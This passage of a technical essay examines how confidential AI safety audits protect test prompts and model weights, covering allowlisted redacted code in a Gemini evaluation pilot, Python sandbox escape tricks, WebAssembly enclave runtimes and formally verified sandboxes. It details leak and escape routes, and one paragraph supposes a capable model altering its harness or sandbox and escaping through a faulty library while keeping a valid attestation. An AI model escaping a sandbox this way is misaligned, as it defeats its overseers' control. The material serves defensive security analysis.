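Trask and colleagues observe that every program consists of functions built from smaller functions, and that at some level these are too elementary to contain a trade secret. PyTorch and JAX, two open-source libraries for building neural networks, provide such elementary functions, including one that adds two tensors (arrays of numbers). If a developer has written its inference code entirely with such a library, its secret lies in which functions the code calls, in what order and with what numbers. Anyone can inspect the functions themselves. Trask and colleagues conclude that if none of these functions sends data out of the enclave, or writes it somewhere it would later leave from, the hidden code cannot do so either.

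They give no worked example, so the following one is invented. An auditor wants a function that runs inside the enclave and computes the share of harmful answers. The developer sees this version:

```python
def harmful_share(answers):
    harmful = 0
    for answer in answers:
        x = count_features(answer)
        # REDACTED: calls torch.mul, torch.sum,
        #           torch.sub, torch.sigmoid
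        if p > 0.5:
            harmful += 1
    return round(harmful / len(answers), 2)
```

The function `count_features`, which the developer can also read, returns three numbers for each answer: how many steps of instructions it contains, how many dangerous materials it names and how many phrases of refusal it uses. The hidden lines are:

```python
z = torch.sub(torch.sum(torch.mul(x, w)), 3.2)
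p = torch.sigmoid(z)
```

Here `w` holds the auditor's secret multipliers, say 0.8, 0.5 and −2.0. An answer with four steps, two materials and no refusal gives *z* = 3.2 + 1.0 − 3.2 = 1.0. The sigmoid function turns this into a *p* of 0.73, so the answer counts as harmful. An answer that names one material and refuses once gives *z* = −4.7 and a *p* of about 0.01, so it doesn't count as harmful.

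A checker such as syft-restrict reads the hidden lines, finds four functions and looks them up on the approved list. If the auditor had added a call to `requests.post`, which sends data to a web address, the checker would have rejected the code. The developer can approve the code without learning the multipliers or the cut-off of 3.2. When the auditor later adjusts those numbers, the visible text and the four calls stay the same, so a developer concerned only about leaks has nothing new to read. The pilot's procedure still requires both parties to approve each computation, but software could give that approval automatically when only the hidden numbers have changed.

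The developer still can't tell whether the score is fair. If the auditor changed 3.2 to −30, every answer in the example would count as harmful, including the refusal, and the checker would find the same four functions. Google could cheat in the other direction with hidden inference code that steers the model's output towards a refusal, using only arithmetic on tensors. Trask and colleagues write that redaction with an approved list lets both parties be confident of the evaluation's "overall privacy and veracity". By veracity they mean that the machine runs the requested program. An approved list supports the privacy claim, but a party that can't read part of a program can't tell whether the program is the one it wanted.

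### What belongs on the list

The privacy argument is valid, because if no single step sends data out, no sequence of those steps does. The hard part is making sure that no single step sends data out.

A reviewer has to consider everything a function does when called, which may be more than its name suggests. According to the documentation for safepyrun, a tool for running a language model's Python code under an approved list, the implementation of an approved function "can perform otherwise-denied operations while it runs". In the documentation's examples, one approved function fetches a web page and another runs a command on the machine. The user of safepyrun adds such functions deliberately, but the parties to an audit might approve one by mistake.

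Some entries would be obvious errors, such as a function that saves a tensor to a shared disk. Others are harder to spot. A function that accepts another function as an argument will call whatever it receives, so the checker has to examine the arguments too. A harmless calculation may stop with an error message that quotes its input, and if the message goes into a log that the cloud company can read, it may reveal a prompt. Much of PyTorch is written in C++ for speed, and C++ permits memory errors like the overlong input described earlier. If an approved function has such an error, hidden code could take over the process by passing the function carefully chosen numbers.

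Reading the names of the approved functions is quick, but verifying the list means reading the functions' code or trusting whoever maintains it. A new version of the library can change that code, so the parties should either freeze the version or review the changes. Trask and colleagues publish neither the list nor its length, so readers can't estimate how long a proper review would take.

### Restricting Python from within

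A correct list also does no good if hidden code can reach other functions without naming them. Python makes this hard to prevent, because it works out what a name refers to while the program is running and allows the program to change it. Suppose a developer's hidden inference code contained these lines:

```python
torch.sum = print
torch.sum(prompt)
```

The only function called is `torch.sum`, which is on the list. But the first line makes that name refer to `print`, so the second line writes the auditor's prompt to the program's output, where a log may record it. A checker can forbid assignments like this one, but it also has to handle code that builds a function's name from pieces of text and looks it up. Other code can start from a harmless object, such as an empty list, and follow Python's internal links to every class the program has loaded, including some that can open files or start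 other programs. These tricks are well known, but Trask and colleagues don't describe syft-restrict's rules in enough detail to tell which of them it stops.

Such restrictions have a discouraging history. Python's standard library once included a module for running untrusted code, but the maintainers withdrew it because it had holes they could not easily fix. Later proposals have met the same objection. In a post to a Python mailing list, Aarnav (2023) proposed new restrictions and asked how code could easily bypass them. He thought of two routes, Python's import machinery and its function for opening files, and suggested restricting those as well. This approach blocks only the routes the designer knows about, so an attacker can still get through by finding one the designer missed.

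RestrictedPython (2025), a long-lived package, compiles code under stricter rules and gives it a limited set of functions. In an example from its documentation, a program stops with an error when it tries to import the module for listing files. The maintainers also have to keep up with changes to Python. A pre-release in March 2025 accepted Python 3.14 with a warning that nobody had yet done a security audit, and the October release added support for that version's new kind of text string. Any new feature may give code a new way to escape the restrictions, so a core that relies on such a package stays stable only if the parties also freeze the version of Python.

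GitLab's *CVE-2026-31220* (2026), a security advisory from May, reports that PySyft 0.9.5 and earlier did not check submitted code for dangerous operations. Once the code was approved, PySyft ran it inside the server's own process without proper isolation, so the code could take over the server. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-546* (2026) rates the flaw's severity at 9.8 out of 10. depscope's *syft* lists RestrictedPython among version 0.9.5's 112 dependencies, so including a restriction tool was evidently not enough to prevent the flaw.

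The pilot added syft-restrict to PySyft 0.10, a version the advisory does not list as affected. Trask and colleagues don't say how version 0.10 isolates approved code. That isolation matters more now than it did in 2024, when both sides read every line and could refuse anything dangerous. A party that approves redacted code can't read the hidden lines, so it depends on the software to catch anything dangerous in them.

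A sandbox outside Python would be a better main defence, with the list of approved functions as a second barrier. The core could run the hidden code as a separate process and use gVisor or a similar tool to block all its network connections, as Edgeless Systems did with its model server. Trask and colleagues report no such sandbox, but the pilot was well suited to one. Google's model server communicated through Unix domain sockets, which connect programs on the same machine, so it should have needed no network once the weights had arrived. With the network blocked and the server's files and logs kept inside the enclave, AVERI's prompts would have been safe even if the server had called unapproved functions.

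Neither a list nor a sandbox stops code from leaking information through the result it is supposed to return. The `harmful_share` function returns one of 101 values, so a hostile version with access to the model's weights could leak fewer than seven bits per run, whereas full text answers could carry far more. This danger was smaller in the pilot, at least if AVERI's code could reach the model only through the socket. In that case, the answers came from Google's own server, and Google had no reason to leak its own weights. Google also received only what AVERI's staff wrote in their report.

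### What AVERI still had to trust

The pilot only partly applied its method, because rewriting Gemini's inference code to use only components from open-source libraries was too large an engineering task. Some proprietary functions remained, and Trask and colleagues admit that, as a result, "not all code could be inspected or allowlisted". They don't say how much code this exception covered. They report that AVERI knew about the exception and accepted it, but they don't mention whether Singapore's institute did.

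*Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, Google DeepMind's announcement (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026), says simply that "Google cannot see the evaluator's test prompts". This fairly describes the protection against a Google employee who tries to read the machine's memory, but it overstates the protection against Google's own inference code. That code handled the prompts in readable form, and AVERI could not inspect all of it. For the part it could not inspect, AVERI relied on Google's good faith and on whatever limits the enclave's operating system placed on outgoing data.

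AVERI also relied on Google to verify the enclave. In the general scheme, each party checks the chip manufacturer's signature itself, but in the pilot Google's services signed and verified the attestation report. An evaluator that checked Intel's and NVIDIA's signatures directly would no longer have to trust Google for that step, though it still could not reproduce Google's builds of the operating system.

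Trask and colleagues define the TCB as running from the firmware, guest kernel and init system up to the container runtime and application image. In the pilot, the attested software included PySyft, Google's libraries for running Gemini and NVIDIA's attestation tools. The GPU's firmware also belongs in the TCB, because the GPU handles the prompts and weights in readable form.

The trusted core in this pilot is large. syft-restrict may be short, but it works only if the Python interpreter, the approved functions and PySyft all work correctly. Judging by version 0.9.5, PySyft also depends on many other packages. Together, all this code far exceeds the 10,000 lines assumed in the earlier illustration of reading costs, and nobody is likely to read all of it for one audit.

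The approved list makes the trusted code easier to trust, though no smaller. It lets an auditor rely on PyTorch or JAX, which many organisations use and anyone can read, instead of inference code that only the developer has seen. Anyone planting a leak in those libraries would have to do it in public, and would find it hard to target a single audit. These advantages don't extend to the proprietary functions that remained in the Gemini code, which Google wrote and outsiders cannot read, so the list helped least where AVERI had the most reason to want protection.

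### Missing evidence

No safety score for Gemini has come out of the pilot. Trask and colleagues also omit the number of prompts and the running time, and they give the version of the AILuminate benchmark as 1.0 in one place and 1.4 in another. Their figure of less than 5 per cent computing overhead comes from NVIDIA's tests of the H100, not from the Gemini runs. They include no measurements or signed attestation report, so outsiders cannot repeat the checks AVERI made before sending its prompts.

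The technical report has thirty authors, all from the organisations that took part, and half of them list Google as an affiliation. OpenMined names Google among PySyft's early funders. According to MINT Research, Brundage said AVERI took no compensation for the work, and AVERI refuses cash from leading AI companies but accepts free credits to use models from several of them, including Google DeepMind. These ties are a reason to want confirmation from somebody outside the project, though they are not evidence that anything went wrong.

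The most useful way to confirm that syft-restrict works would be to try to break it. An independent team could write hidden inference code that tries to smuggle a known marker out of the enclave by renaming functions, triggering error messages or misusing approved functions, then publish how many attempts succeeded. Trask and colleagues report no such test, so the evidence that syft-restrict works is its design and the absence of any known leak.

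Such a test would matter even more for evaluating highly capable models on cybersecurity, one of the future uses they propose. They speculate that if a model tried to alter its harness, weights or sandbox, the enclave's hash would no longer match the attestation and the machine would stop at once. But the chip measures the code only at launch, and nothing in the described design repeats the measurement or halts the machine if the code changes later. A model that broke out through a faulty library function could keep running under a valid attestation, so the protection would have to come from the sandbox.

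## WebAssembly runtimes inside enclaves: Twine and Veracruz

Python is hard to confine because a running program can reach almost everything else in its process. WebAssembly, an instruction format for an imaginary processor, avoids this problem because it has no instructions for opening files, sending data over a network or calling the operating system. Browser makers designed it to run compiled programs inside web pages. Compilers for C, C++, Rust, Go and many other languages can produce WebAssembly files, called modules, and a program called a runtime executes them on the real processor. The same module runs on Intel, AMD and Arm chips.

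In an audit, the runtime would be part of the core and would load the auditor's test and scoring code as a module. Two research systems, Twine and Veracruz, already run a WebAssembly runtime inside an enclave. Neither was designed for AI audits, but both can run code that some of the parties have never read.

### What a module can reach

A module keeps its data in a linear memory, a single block of bytes numbered from zero. An address in the module is a position in this block, and the runtime checks that every read and write stays within the block.

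Suppose a scoring module has 16 pages of memory, each 65,536 bytes, so its valid addresses run from 0 to 1,048,575. Through a bug or on purpose, the module tries to read four bytes starting at 1,048,574, and the last two lie outside its memory. The runtime adds 4 to the address, finds that the sum exceeds 1,048,576 and stops the module with a trap, an error the module cannot catch. A read at a very large address fails in the same way, because the runtime does the addition with enough digits that the sum cannot wrap round to a small number.

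The module's instructions and return addresses are not in linear memory, so the module cannot overwrite them. A jump can go only to the start of an enclosing loop or the end of an enclosing block. Before running the module, the runtime checks that each ordinary call passes the right number and types of values. Other calls select a function from a table while the program runs. The runtime checks the selected function's type during the call and traps if it differs from the expected type.

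These rules stop the overlong-input attack described earlier from reaching the core, because in WebAssembly the input can overwrite only the module's own data. That data includes the count of correct answers, so the attack could still change the score.

A module reaches the outside world only through functions that the host program supplies. The module lists the functions it needs, and it doesn't start if any are missing. Most runtimes offer a standard set called the WebAssembly System Interface (WASI), which covers files, clocks, random numbers and network connections. The version described in *TWINE* (Ménétrey, Pasin and colleagues, 2021) had 45 functions.

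WASI gives a program access to files through numbered handles. Suppose the core has given the scorer handle 3, which grants read-only access to the directory `/tests`, and the scorer tries to open the model's weights.

1. The scorer calls the WASI function `path_open` with handle 3 and the path `../weights/model.bin`.
2. The runtime looks up handle 3 in a table outside the module's memory.
3. The runtime follows the path, finds that it leads out of `/tests` and refuses.
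4. The scorer receives an error number instead of a new handle.

The runtime's table contains no entry for `/weights`, so guessing another handle doesn't give access to it. A core can rule out file access altogether by leaving `path_open` out of the functions it supplies.

### Twine: a runtime in an SGX enclave

Twine runs WebAssembly inside Intel SGX. Ménétrey and colleagues considered six runtimes and chose the WebAssembly Micro Runtime (WAMR), mainly because it is small, has few dependencies and is written in C, which Intel's SGX tools support. WAMR's binary takes up 50 KiB if it only runs modules already compiled to native code, and 85 KiB with an interpreter, which executes WebAssembly instructions directly. In an early version of Twine, the complete enclave took up 567 KiB on disk. The enclave of SGX-LKL, which runs ordinary Linux programs in SGX by including a Linux kernel, took up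 79,200 KiB, about 140 times as much.

The hardware protects the program from the host, and WebAssembly adds protection in the other direction. Some WASI functions still depend on the host. SGX has no trusted clock, for example, so Twine gets the time from the host and checks only that it never runs backwards. Twine encrypts files before the host stores them, but the host can see their names, sizes and access times, and can replace a file with an older version. A build option removes the calls to the host's ordinary functions. This would suit an audit, because a scorer can run without a disk or a clock.

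In *A Comprehensive Trusted Runtime for WebAssembly with Intel SGX* (2023), Ménétrey, Pasin and colleagues added attestation of the module. The runtime hashes the module as it loads, before any untrusted code runs. The chip then signs a report that covers both this hash (*c* in the two-hash design) and the enclave's measurement (*m*).

The credit-scoring company Credora has used Twine to compute risk scores from its clients' confidential trading positions with code that it keeps secret, a problem much like an audit's. Clients can read the open-source runtime to check that it confines Credora's modules, whatever those modules contain.

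Twine normally gets its speed by running native code compiled from the module in advance. This is a weakness because the compiler inserts the bounds checks, so whoever compiles the module can leave them out or add a direct call to the host. Ménétrey and colleagues suggest compiling inside Twine, compiling in a second enclave, or having both parties compare the native code's hash with the one they expect from the WebAssembly version. The last remedy doesn't work for secret tests, because the developer has no WebAssembly version to compile. Compiling inside the enclave adds a compiler to the trusted code. An audit's best choice is probably WAMR's interpreter, which is small. It is slower, but a scorer usually has little to compute.

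The slowdowns below are from the 2023 paper and are relative to native code outside an enclave (native = 1). SQLite is a widely used database program, and TLS is the usual protocol for encrypted connections.

| Workload | WebAssembly, no enclave | Twine in SGX |
|---|---|---|
| SQLite's speed test, database in memory | 1.7 | about 3.6 |
| SQLite's speed test, database in a file | 1.6 | about 3.2 |
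| Hash functions | 1.3 | 1.4 |
| Public-key cryptography | 3.3 | 5.1 |
| TLS sessions | 2.4 | 3.6 |
| Random reads from a database file of up to 88 MiB | 1.3 | 18.3 |

The Twine figures for the SQLite speed tests are approximate because they were calculated by multiplying two reported averages. In the 2021 paper, WebAssembly alone slowed the in-memory speed test by a factor of 4.1, compared with the newer figure of 1.7, so anyone relying on the older figure would overestimate the slowdown.

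The slow random reads come mostly from SGX, since native code in SGX-LKL was 20.4 times slower on the same test, slightly worse than Twine. The test processor had only 93 MiB of usable enclave memory, whereas newer ones offer up to 512 GiB. In Credora's production system, one round of scoring for 522 clients took 4 minutes 51 seconds with Twine and 3 minutes 23 seconds without it.

Twine's threat model is too weak for an audit. Ménétrey and colleagues assume that the hosted program is curious but follows the rules, and that the WebAssembly runtime has no exploitable flaws. A developer has to consider that test code may be written to attack the runtime, and that even one flaw could then expose the weights.

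### Veracruz: one runtime and a policy file

Twine attests to a module but does not specify who may supply it, who provides its data or who gets the result. Veracruz, a system from Arm Research and partners, specifies all three in a policy file that all parties agree on before the computation. Brossard, Bryant and colleagues describe versions for Amazon's Nitro Enclaves and Arm's enclave technology in *Private delegated computations using strong isolation*.

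The policy is public. It identifies the host by network address and every other party by a cryptographic certificate. It states which parties supply data, which one supplies the program and which ones receive the result. It also contains the hashes of the Veracruz runtime and the permitted program, the location of each input and output, and the program's rights. The program is usually allowed to read the inputs, write the output and generate random numbers. The Veracruz project's *CLI QUICKSTART* shows a command-line tool that builds a policy file from a list of certificates, each followed by the directories its owner may use.

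A policy for a simple audit might assign the roles as follows.

| Party | Supplies | Receives |
|---|---|---|
| Auditor | Test program in `/program`, prompts in `/tests` | Score |
| Developer | Weights in `/weights` | Score |
| Host | The machine | Nothing |

The host starts an enclave that contains only the Veracruz runtime. Each party checks that the attested runtime has the hash listed in the policy, then sends its program or data over an encrypted connection that ends inside the enclave. The runtime keeps everything in memory as files. When a receiver asks for the result, the runtime runs the program, reads the output file and sends it to the receivers named in the policy.

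As in the two-hash design, each party reviews and rebuilds the stable part, here the runtime, only once. A new test changes one hash in the policy, which is a short text file. If fifty tests were packed into separate enclave images, every party would have fifty measurements to check. In a video-analysis service that Brossard and colleagues built, the camera owner's program automatically checks the policy before sending the decryption key. A developer's program could likewise accept any policy that differs from the last one only in the test program's hash.

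The parties also need to know that the enclave has loaded the policy they agreed on. The runtime's certificate contains the hash of the runtime but not of the policy, so the runtime has to send the policy's hash over the encrypted connection. This is safe if the reviewed runtime sends the hash of the policy it actually loaded.

Veracruz adds a trusted party, a proxy attestation service that checks the hardware's report and issues the runtime's certificate so that small devices don't have to deal with each manufacturer's format. The service doesn't run in an enclave, and a dishonest operator could certify any program as the Veracruz runtime. The few parties to an audit all have ordinary computers, so they would do better to check the hardware's report directly.

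An audit would also need other changes to the design. The policy identifies the program by hash but the data only by location and supplier, so an auditor could swap in easier prompts, or a developer could swap in a different model. Adding hashes of the prompts and the model to the policy would prevent this. Veracruz also delivers the result over an encrypted connection, which assures the receiver that the result is genuine but gives it no proof to show a regulator or customer. The core should have the hardware sign the result together with the policy's hash.

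The remaining change is that the auditor's secret program must be able to query the model without reading its weights. Brossard and colleagues warn that a secret program could copy confidential inputs into the result, so the other parties must trust its supplier not to collude with the receiver. In the audit above, the auditor both supplies the program and receives the result, so the developer has no protection if the program can read `/weights`.

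### What Veracruz measured

The video-analysis service used a neural network to detect objects in 240 frames of high-definition video. On an Amazon server, native code took 1,591 seconds, WebAssembly in the ordinary runtime Wasmtime took 2,221 seconds, and Veracruz in a Nitro enclave took 2,317 seconds. Most of the added time came from WebAssembly, whose compiler made poorer use of the processor's instructions for handling several numbers at once. On PolyBench/C, a set of small numerical programs, WebAssembly was on average only about 13 per cent slower than native code, and the enclave added about 3 per cent.

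Another test used a small network that recognises handwritten digits. Training on 10,000 images took 8.0 seconds natively and 17.1 seconds in Veracruz. Recognising an image took 0.61 seconds natively and 2.51 seconds in Veracruz, and this fourfold slowdown is the most relevant result for running a model inside a module.

During setup of the video service in a Nitro enclave, the attestation service took 3.1 seconds to check the runtime, loading the program took 0.8 seconds, and loading the network and the video took 282 seconds. Changing the test program is therefore quick, and moving a large model into the enclave takes most of the setup time. Brossard and colleagues also compared Veracruz with fully homomorphic encryption, which computes on encrypted data without trusting any hardware. For the largest matrices they multiplied, the encrypted computation took about 40 minutes and Veracruz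 took about an eighth of a second.

### Maintenance in 2025 and 2026

An auditor cannot adopt Veracruz as it stands. The project archived its code on 18 February 2026 and says it no longer maintains the code. The latest release listed in an older copy of the project's introduction dates from June 2022. The archived code will get no fixes for flaws found later in its WebAssembly engine, so it is unsuitable for protecting valuable weights.

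Twine has been merged into WAMR and no longer exists as a separate system. Intel is phasing out SGX, so the parts of Twine written for SGX will become useless. The runtime can run in a virtual machine protected by Intel TDX or its AMD equivalent, but this adds an operating system to the trusted code, which largely cancels Twine's size advantage.

No project has clearly taken over Veracruz's combination of a general runtime and a policy file. Apache Teaclave, once a similar framework, now focuses on toolkits for building enclave programs. The Confidential Computing Consortium's page lists Enarx, which also runs WebAssembly in enclaves, but it lists Veracruz too, so a listing is poor evidence that a project is maintained. The newer systems described earlier, including Attestable Audits, the Gemini pilot and Continuum, run ordinary programs in protected virtual machines. Those that specify a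 sandbox use containers or gVisor.

This route is easier for developers, who can keep their existing code and use a GPU. But it gives untrusted code a much wider interface, because even gVisor has to imitate most of Linux. An auditor who wants WebAssembly's narrower interface could put a maintained runtime in a protected virtual machine and write a new policy layer.

### A narrow interface to the model

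The test driver, which sends the prompts, and the scorer can both run as WebAssembly. Many auditors write these in Python, but the Python interpreter can also be compiled to WebAssembly. The trick of renaming `torch.sum` to `print` would then achieve nothing, because the module's printed output goes only where the core sends it. The interpreter would also run inside the sandbox, so a flaw in it could compromise the score but not the weights. Scorers that use a neural network, such as the toxicity classifier in Attestable Audits, are harder to run this way. A small classifier might still be fast enough at a quarter of its normal speed, but a large one would have to run outside the module.

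The model server should also stay outside the WebAssembly runtime. WebAssembly has no GPU instructions, and the Attestable Audits prototype was very slow without a GPU. Brossard and colleagues considered it hard to establish trust in an accelerator outside the enclave, but GPUs such as NVIDIA's H100 can now attest to their own state, as in the Gemini pilot. The server can therefore run natively beside the WebAssembly runtime, in its own sandbox.

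Veracruz offers a precedent for connecting the two. It lets a module call fast native code by writing a request to a special file and reading the reply from it. Calling native code this way cut the time for one data-conversion task from 375 to 238 seconds. An audit could use the same method, but dedicated functions would leave the core with less untrusted text to interpret. The following four functions would be enough for most tests that exchange text with a model.

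| Function | What the core does | What the tests learn | What the model server learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| `open_chat()` | Starts an empty conversation and returns its number | The number | That a conversation has begun |
| `ask(chat, address, length)` | Copies a prompt from the module's memory, sends it to the server and stores the answer | The answer's length | The prompt |
| `read_answer(address, size)` | Copies the stored answer into the module's memory | The answer | Nothing |
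| `report(score)` | Passes a whole number from 0 to 1,000 to the release rule and stops the module | Nothing | Nothing |

A multiple-choice test would call `open_chat`, `ask` and `read_answer` once for each question, compare the letters with its answer key and call `report` at the end. A longer task would call `ask` repeatedly in the same conversation. The module needs no WASI functions for files, clocks or networks, because the core can place the prompts in the module's memory at the start.

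None of the four functions returns weights, the model's internal values or the probability of each possible next token. Exact probabilities would give the tests much more information about the weights than text does. Some multiple-choice tests compare the probabilities of the letters A to D, so an auditor would have to rewrite these to use the letter the model produces. The core, not the tests, should set the maximum answer length and the degree of randomness, because unusual settings could let the server detect the audit.

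With this interface, the developer can let the tests run without reading them, because the module never holds the weights and can send out only one number. The auditor gets less protection, because the core still has to confine the model server, and even a confined server could return false answers.

The interface needs careful review, because the core's native code does the copying and WebAssembly's bounds checks don't apply to it. Suppose the scorer has 1,048,576 bytes of memory and calls `ask` with address 1,048,000 and length 5,000. The last 4,424 bytes lie beyond the module's memory. If the core doesn't check the range, it will send whatever is stored there, perhaps a decryption key, to the model server as part of a prompt. The same mistake in `read_answer` would be worse, since it would overwrite the core's memory with text the model wrote.

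## Proving that a WebAssembly sandbox holds: vWasm and WaVe

The WebAssembly standard requires a module to stop when it reads outside its own memory. But a compiler usually translates the module into machine code before it runs, and that code stays in bounds only if the translation is correct. WebAssembly's checks also don't cover the functions that the host supplies, such as `ask` and `read_answer` in the interface proposed above. A mistake in the compiler or in these functions could let a hostile test read the model's weights.

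### How WebAssembly sandboxes have failed

To save time, many compilers leave out explicit bounds checks. An address in WebAssembly is the sum of two 32-bit numbers, so it fits in 33 bits and must fall within the 8 gigabytes that follow the start of the module's memory. The runtime reserves 8 gigabytes for each module, makes at most the first 4 usable and has the processor stop any program that touches the rest.

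This works only if the compiler computes the address correctly. INCIBE's *CVE-2023-26489* (2023) reports that Cranelift, the main compiler in the Wasmtime runtime, computed some addresses on x86-64 processors with 35 bits instead of 33. According to Launchpad's *CVE 2023-26489*, a malicious module could therefore read and write memory up to about 34 gigabytes away. In an audit, that range could have included the model's weights. OSV's *CVE-2023-26489* (2023) rates the flaw's severity 9.9 out of 10.

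Three years later, the Bytecode Alliance, the organisation behind Wasmtime, published twelve security advisories on one day. *Wasmtime's April 9, 2026 Security Advisories* (2026) states that this was triple the total for 2025, which implies four that year. Wasmtime's developers found eleven of the twelve flaws in a three-week search using AI agents, which looked for flaws and then tried to reproduce them. A user reported the twelfth, which was minor.

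| Where the agents found faults | Number | Kind of fault and worst consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Winch, a newer compiler | 4 | Wrong memory access; a module could escape the sandbox (critical) |
| Cranelift | 2 | Wrong translation of a memory access; a module could escape the sandbox (critical) |
| Passing text between modules | 3 | Reads and writes out of bounds; crash |
| Other runtime code | 2 | Crash; data left over from another module |

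Neither critical fault affected a default installation. Users have to select Winch themselves, as JuliaLang's *Wasmtime with Winch compiler backend on aarch64* explains. The critical Cranelift fault occurred only on 64-bit Arm processors. According to JuliaLang's *Wasmtime*, it also required a module with 64-bit addresses and a host that had turned off the default protection against Spectre, a class of attack that exploits a processor's predictions of what to run next.

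The number of advisories rose because the developers searched harder, so the rise isn't evidence that Wasmtime had become less safe. The agents also found no new security faults after the second week, which is mildly reassuring. But some of these faults had gone undetected for a long time, even though Wasmtime already had memory-safe source code, continuous random testing and a formal verification of part of Cranelift. A party that wanted to cheat in an audit could run similar agents on the core and keep the findings secret.

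Fixing one fault can also leave similar ones in place. NixOS's *Wasmtime segfault or unused out-of-sandbox load with f64.copysign operator on x86-64* describes an earlier Cranelift fault that could crash the host or load data from outside the sandbox, though the module could not see that data. One of the April advisories reports the same kind of fault in a different instruction.

Host functions have a similar record. *WaVe*, by Johnson, Laufer and colleagues, describes a bug in Native Client, an older Google sandbox, whose bounds check added an offset to a length without allowing for overflow. Suppose `ask` had the same bug and a scorer with 1,048,576 bytes of memory called it with address 4,294,967,000 and length 1,000. In 32-bit arithmetic the sum wraps round to 704, so the call would pass the check. Johnson and colleagues found similar faults in two WebAssembly runtimes, Wasmer and WAMR,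 the runtime inside Twine. Wasmer's function for deleting a directory checked and corrected the path but then passed the original to the operating system, so a module could delete directories outside its own area.

### vWasm: a proof about the compiler's output

*Provably-Safe Multilingual Software Sandboxing using WebAssembly* (Bosamiya, Lim and Parno, 2022) presents two compilers meant to rule out such escapes whatever the module contains. In the first, vWasm, a front end turns WebAssembly into a simpler internal form and optimises it. A sandboxing pass then rewrites this code so that no memory access or jump can leave the sandbox, and a printer writes the result as x86-64 assembly.

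The proof covers the sandboxing pass. The front end needs no proof, because the pass must produce safe code from any input, including hostile code. A proof of ordinary compiler correctness, by contrast, would have to cover every stage.

To state the theorem, Bosamiya and colleagues define a mathematical model of the processor. Its state includes a field, *ok*, which keeps the value AllOk only while the program has done nothing invalid, such as reading outside its memory. Let *c* be any program, *c*′ the code that the pass produces from it, and *s* the starting state. Write run(*n*, *c*′, *s*) for the state after *n* steps. The theorem, slightly simplified, is

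*ok*(*s*) = AllOk ⟹ for every *n*, *ok*(run(*n*, *c*′, *s*)) = AllOk.

It also assumes that the sandbox has a reasonable size and that execution starts at a valid place in the code. The pass may reject a program with an error instead of producing *c*′.

The proof divides the code into groups of instructions. It first shows that a program can enter a group only at its start and leave only at its end, so hostile code cannot jump past a check. It then shows that any group that starts in an AllOk state also ends in one. The program starts in an AllOk state, so it stays in one however long it runs.

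The pass confines most addresses with a bitwise AND, which here keeps only the lowest bits. In a sandbox of 1,048,576 bytes, the address 1,048,580 becomes 4. The WebAssembly standard requires the program to stop in this case, but under vWasm it may continue with the wrong data. The program may then corrupt its own memory, but it cannot harm anything outside the sandbox.

vWasm took about two person-years to develop and has 14,785 lines of code and proof. Most of its trusted code is in the processor model and the printer, which together have 3,526 lines. At the 200 lines an hour assumed earlier, a reviewer needs about 18 hours for these, compared with 74 for everything. The reviewer can skip the rest because F*, the proof tool, checks it or because a mistake there cannot break the sandbox. F* needs about 14 minutes to check the whole project, so every party could repeat the proof when it rebuilds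 the core.

The theorem does not cover speculative-execution attacks such as Spectre, other timing leaks, or badly designed host functions, so it doesn't rule out a test that infers part of the weights from the processor's timing. The interface proposed above gives tests no clock, which makes such an attack harder but doesn't exclude it.

On thirty numerical programs, vWasm's compiled code ran two to three times as fast as interpreters and 3.5 to 7.5 times slower than code from other compilers. Sandboxing accounted for only 0.2 per cent of the running time. Almost all the slowness came from the simple front end, which developers could improve without changing the proof.

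### rWasm: relying on the Rust compiler

The second compiler, rWasm, translates WebAssembly into Rust, a programming language whose compiler rejects code that could access memory improperly. Programmers can switch off this protection in sections marked "unsafe", but rWasm adds a line to its output that forbids such sections. If a mistake in rWasm produced dangerous code, the Rust compiler would reject it, so isolation does not depend on trusting rWasm or the code it generates.

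rWasm took one person-month and about 3,700 lines. On average, its output was only 3 to 26 per cent slower than that of three fast runtimes, including Wasmtime, though a fourth was almost twice as fast. Bosamiya and colleagues also tried both compilers on an old image converter with a known memory error. A malicious image crashed the native version in a state the attacker controlled, whereas the rWasm and vWasm versions stopped and returned control to the host program. With a harmless image, rWasm's version took 1.3 times as long as native code and vWasm's 3.8 times.

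rWasm requires trusting the large Rust compiler. Rust's maintainers treat any hole in its memory protection as a security fault, but nobody has proved that the compiler has none. The tests are secret, so the developer can't compile them itself, and the enclave would have to contain the whole compiler. Compiling one of the numerical programs took 137 seconds on average with rWasm, compared with 16 with vWasm. A scorer has little to compute, so the smaller amount of trusted code seems worth vWasm's slower compiled code.

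### WaVe: proofs about the host functions

Both compilers confine the module but do not cover the host functions it calls. WaVe, a runtime written in Rust and published in 2023, covers them. It supplies the 45 standard WASI functions and some for networking, and a proof tool called Prusti checks these functions when a developer compiles the runtime.

Johnson and colleagues wrote two specifications for Prusti. One describes what each operating-system call can do, in only as much detail as security requires. For the call that reads a file, it gives only which file the call reads and which bytes of memory it may overwrite. The other is a safety policy that defines which of these effects are allowed.

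Prusti keeps a list of effects while it analyses a function. When it reaches a call that writes *len* bytes at address *p*, it adds that write to the list and tries to prove four conditions, where *b* is the start of the module's memory and *L* its length:

- *p* ≥ *b*
- *p* + *len* < *b* + *L*
- *b* ≤ *b* + *L*
- *p* ≤ *p* + *len*

The last two can fail in computer arithmetic when a sum wraps round, as in the example with `ask`. If Prusti cannot prove all four for every possible input, the runtime does not compile. Every function that starts with a safe list must also end with one. The list starts empty, which is safe, so any sequence of calls is safe, whatever arguments the module passes.

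The policy confines each module's file access to one directory. WaVe first replaces any symbolic links in a file path, which are files that redirect to other locations, and Prusti checks that none remain. The resulting path must not go above the module's directory at any point. A module may use only two common network protocols, TCP and UDP, and may connect only to addresses on a list that it cannot change. In an audit, that list would be empty.

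A proof that code follows a policy does not protect against mistakes in the policy. As printed in the paper, the rule about climbing checks every part of the path except the last, so it would accept the path `..`, which leads to the parent directory. The surrounding text describes a rule without this gap, so the mistake may never have reached the code. If it did, Prusti could not have reported it, because the tool only checks the functions against the policy as written.

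The policy takes up only 43 of WaVe's 7,264 lines, and the description of the operating systems another 567. Supporting definitions and additions to Prusti bring the total that a reviewer has to trust to 1,357 lines, which take about seven hours to read. Johnson and colleagues also tested the specifications with random inputs for 24 hours and found one fault, which was that WaVe did not close a directory when a module ended. This could eventually exhaust the host's file handles but did not break isolation.

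The proof adds no overhead at run time. On average, WaVe's host functions took 2.16 times as long as direct calls to the operating system, and Wasmtime's took 2.43 times as long. In a database test with 811,000 calls, WaVe added 11 per cent to the time spent in those calls and Wasmtime added 59 per cent. Part of the difference comes from Wasmtime's support for features that WaVe lacks, so verification did not necessarily make the code faster.

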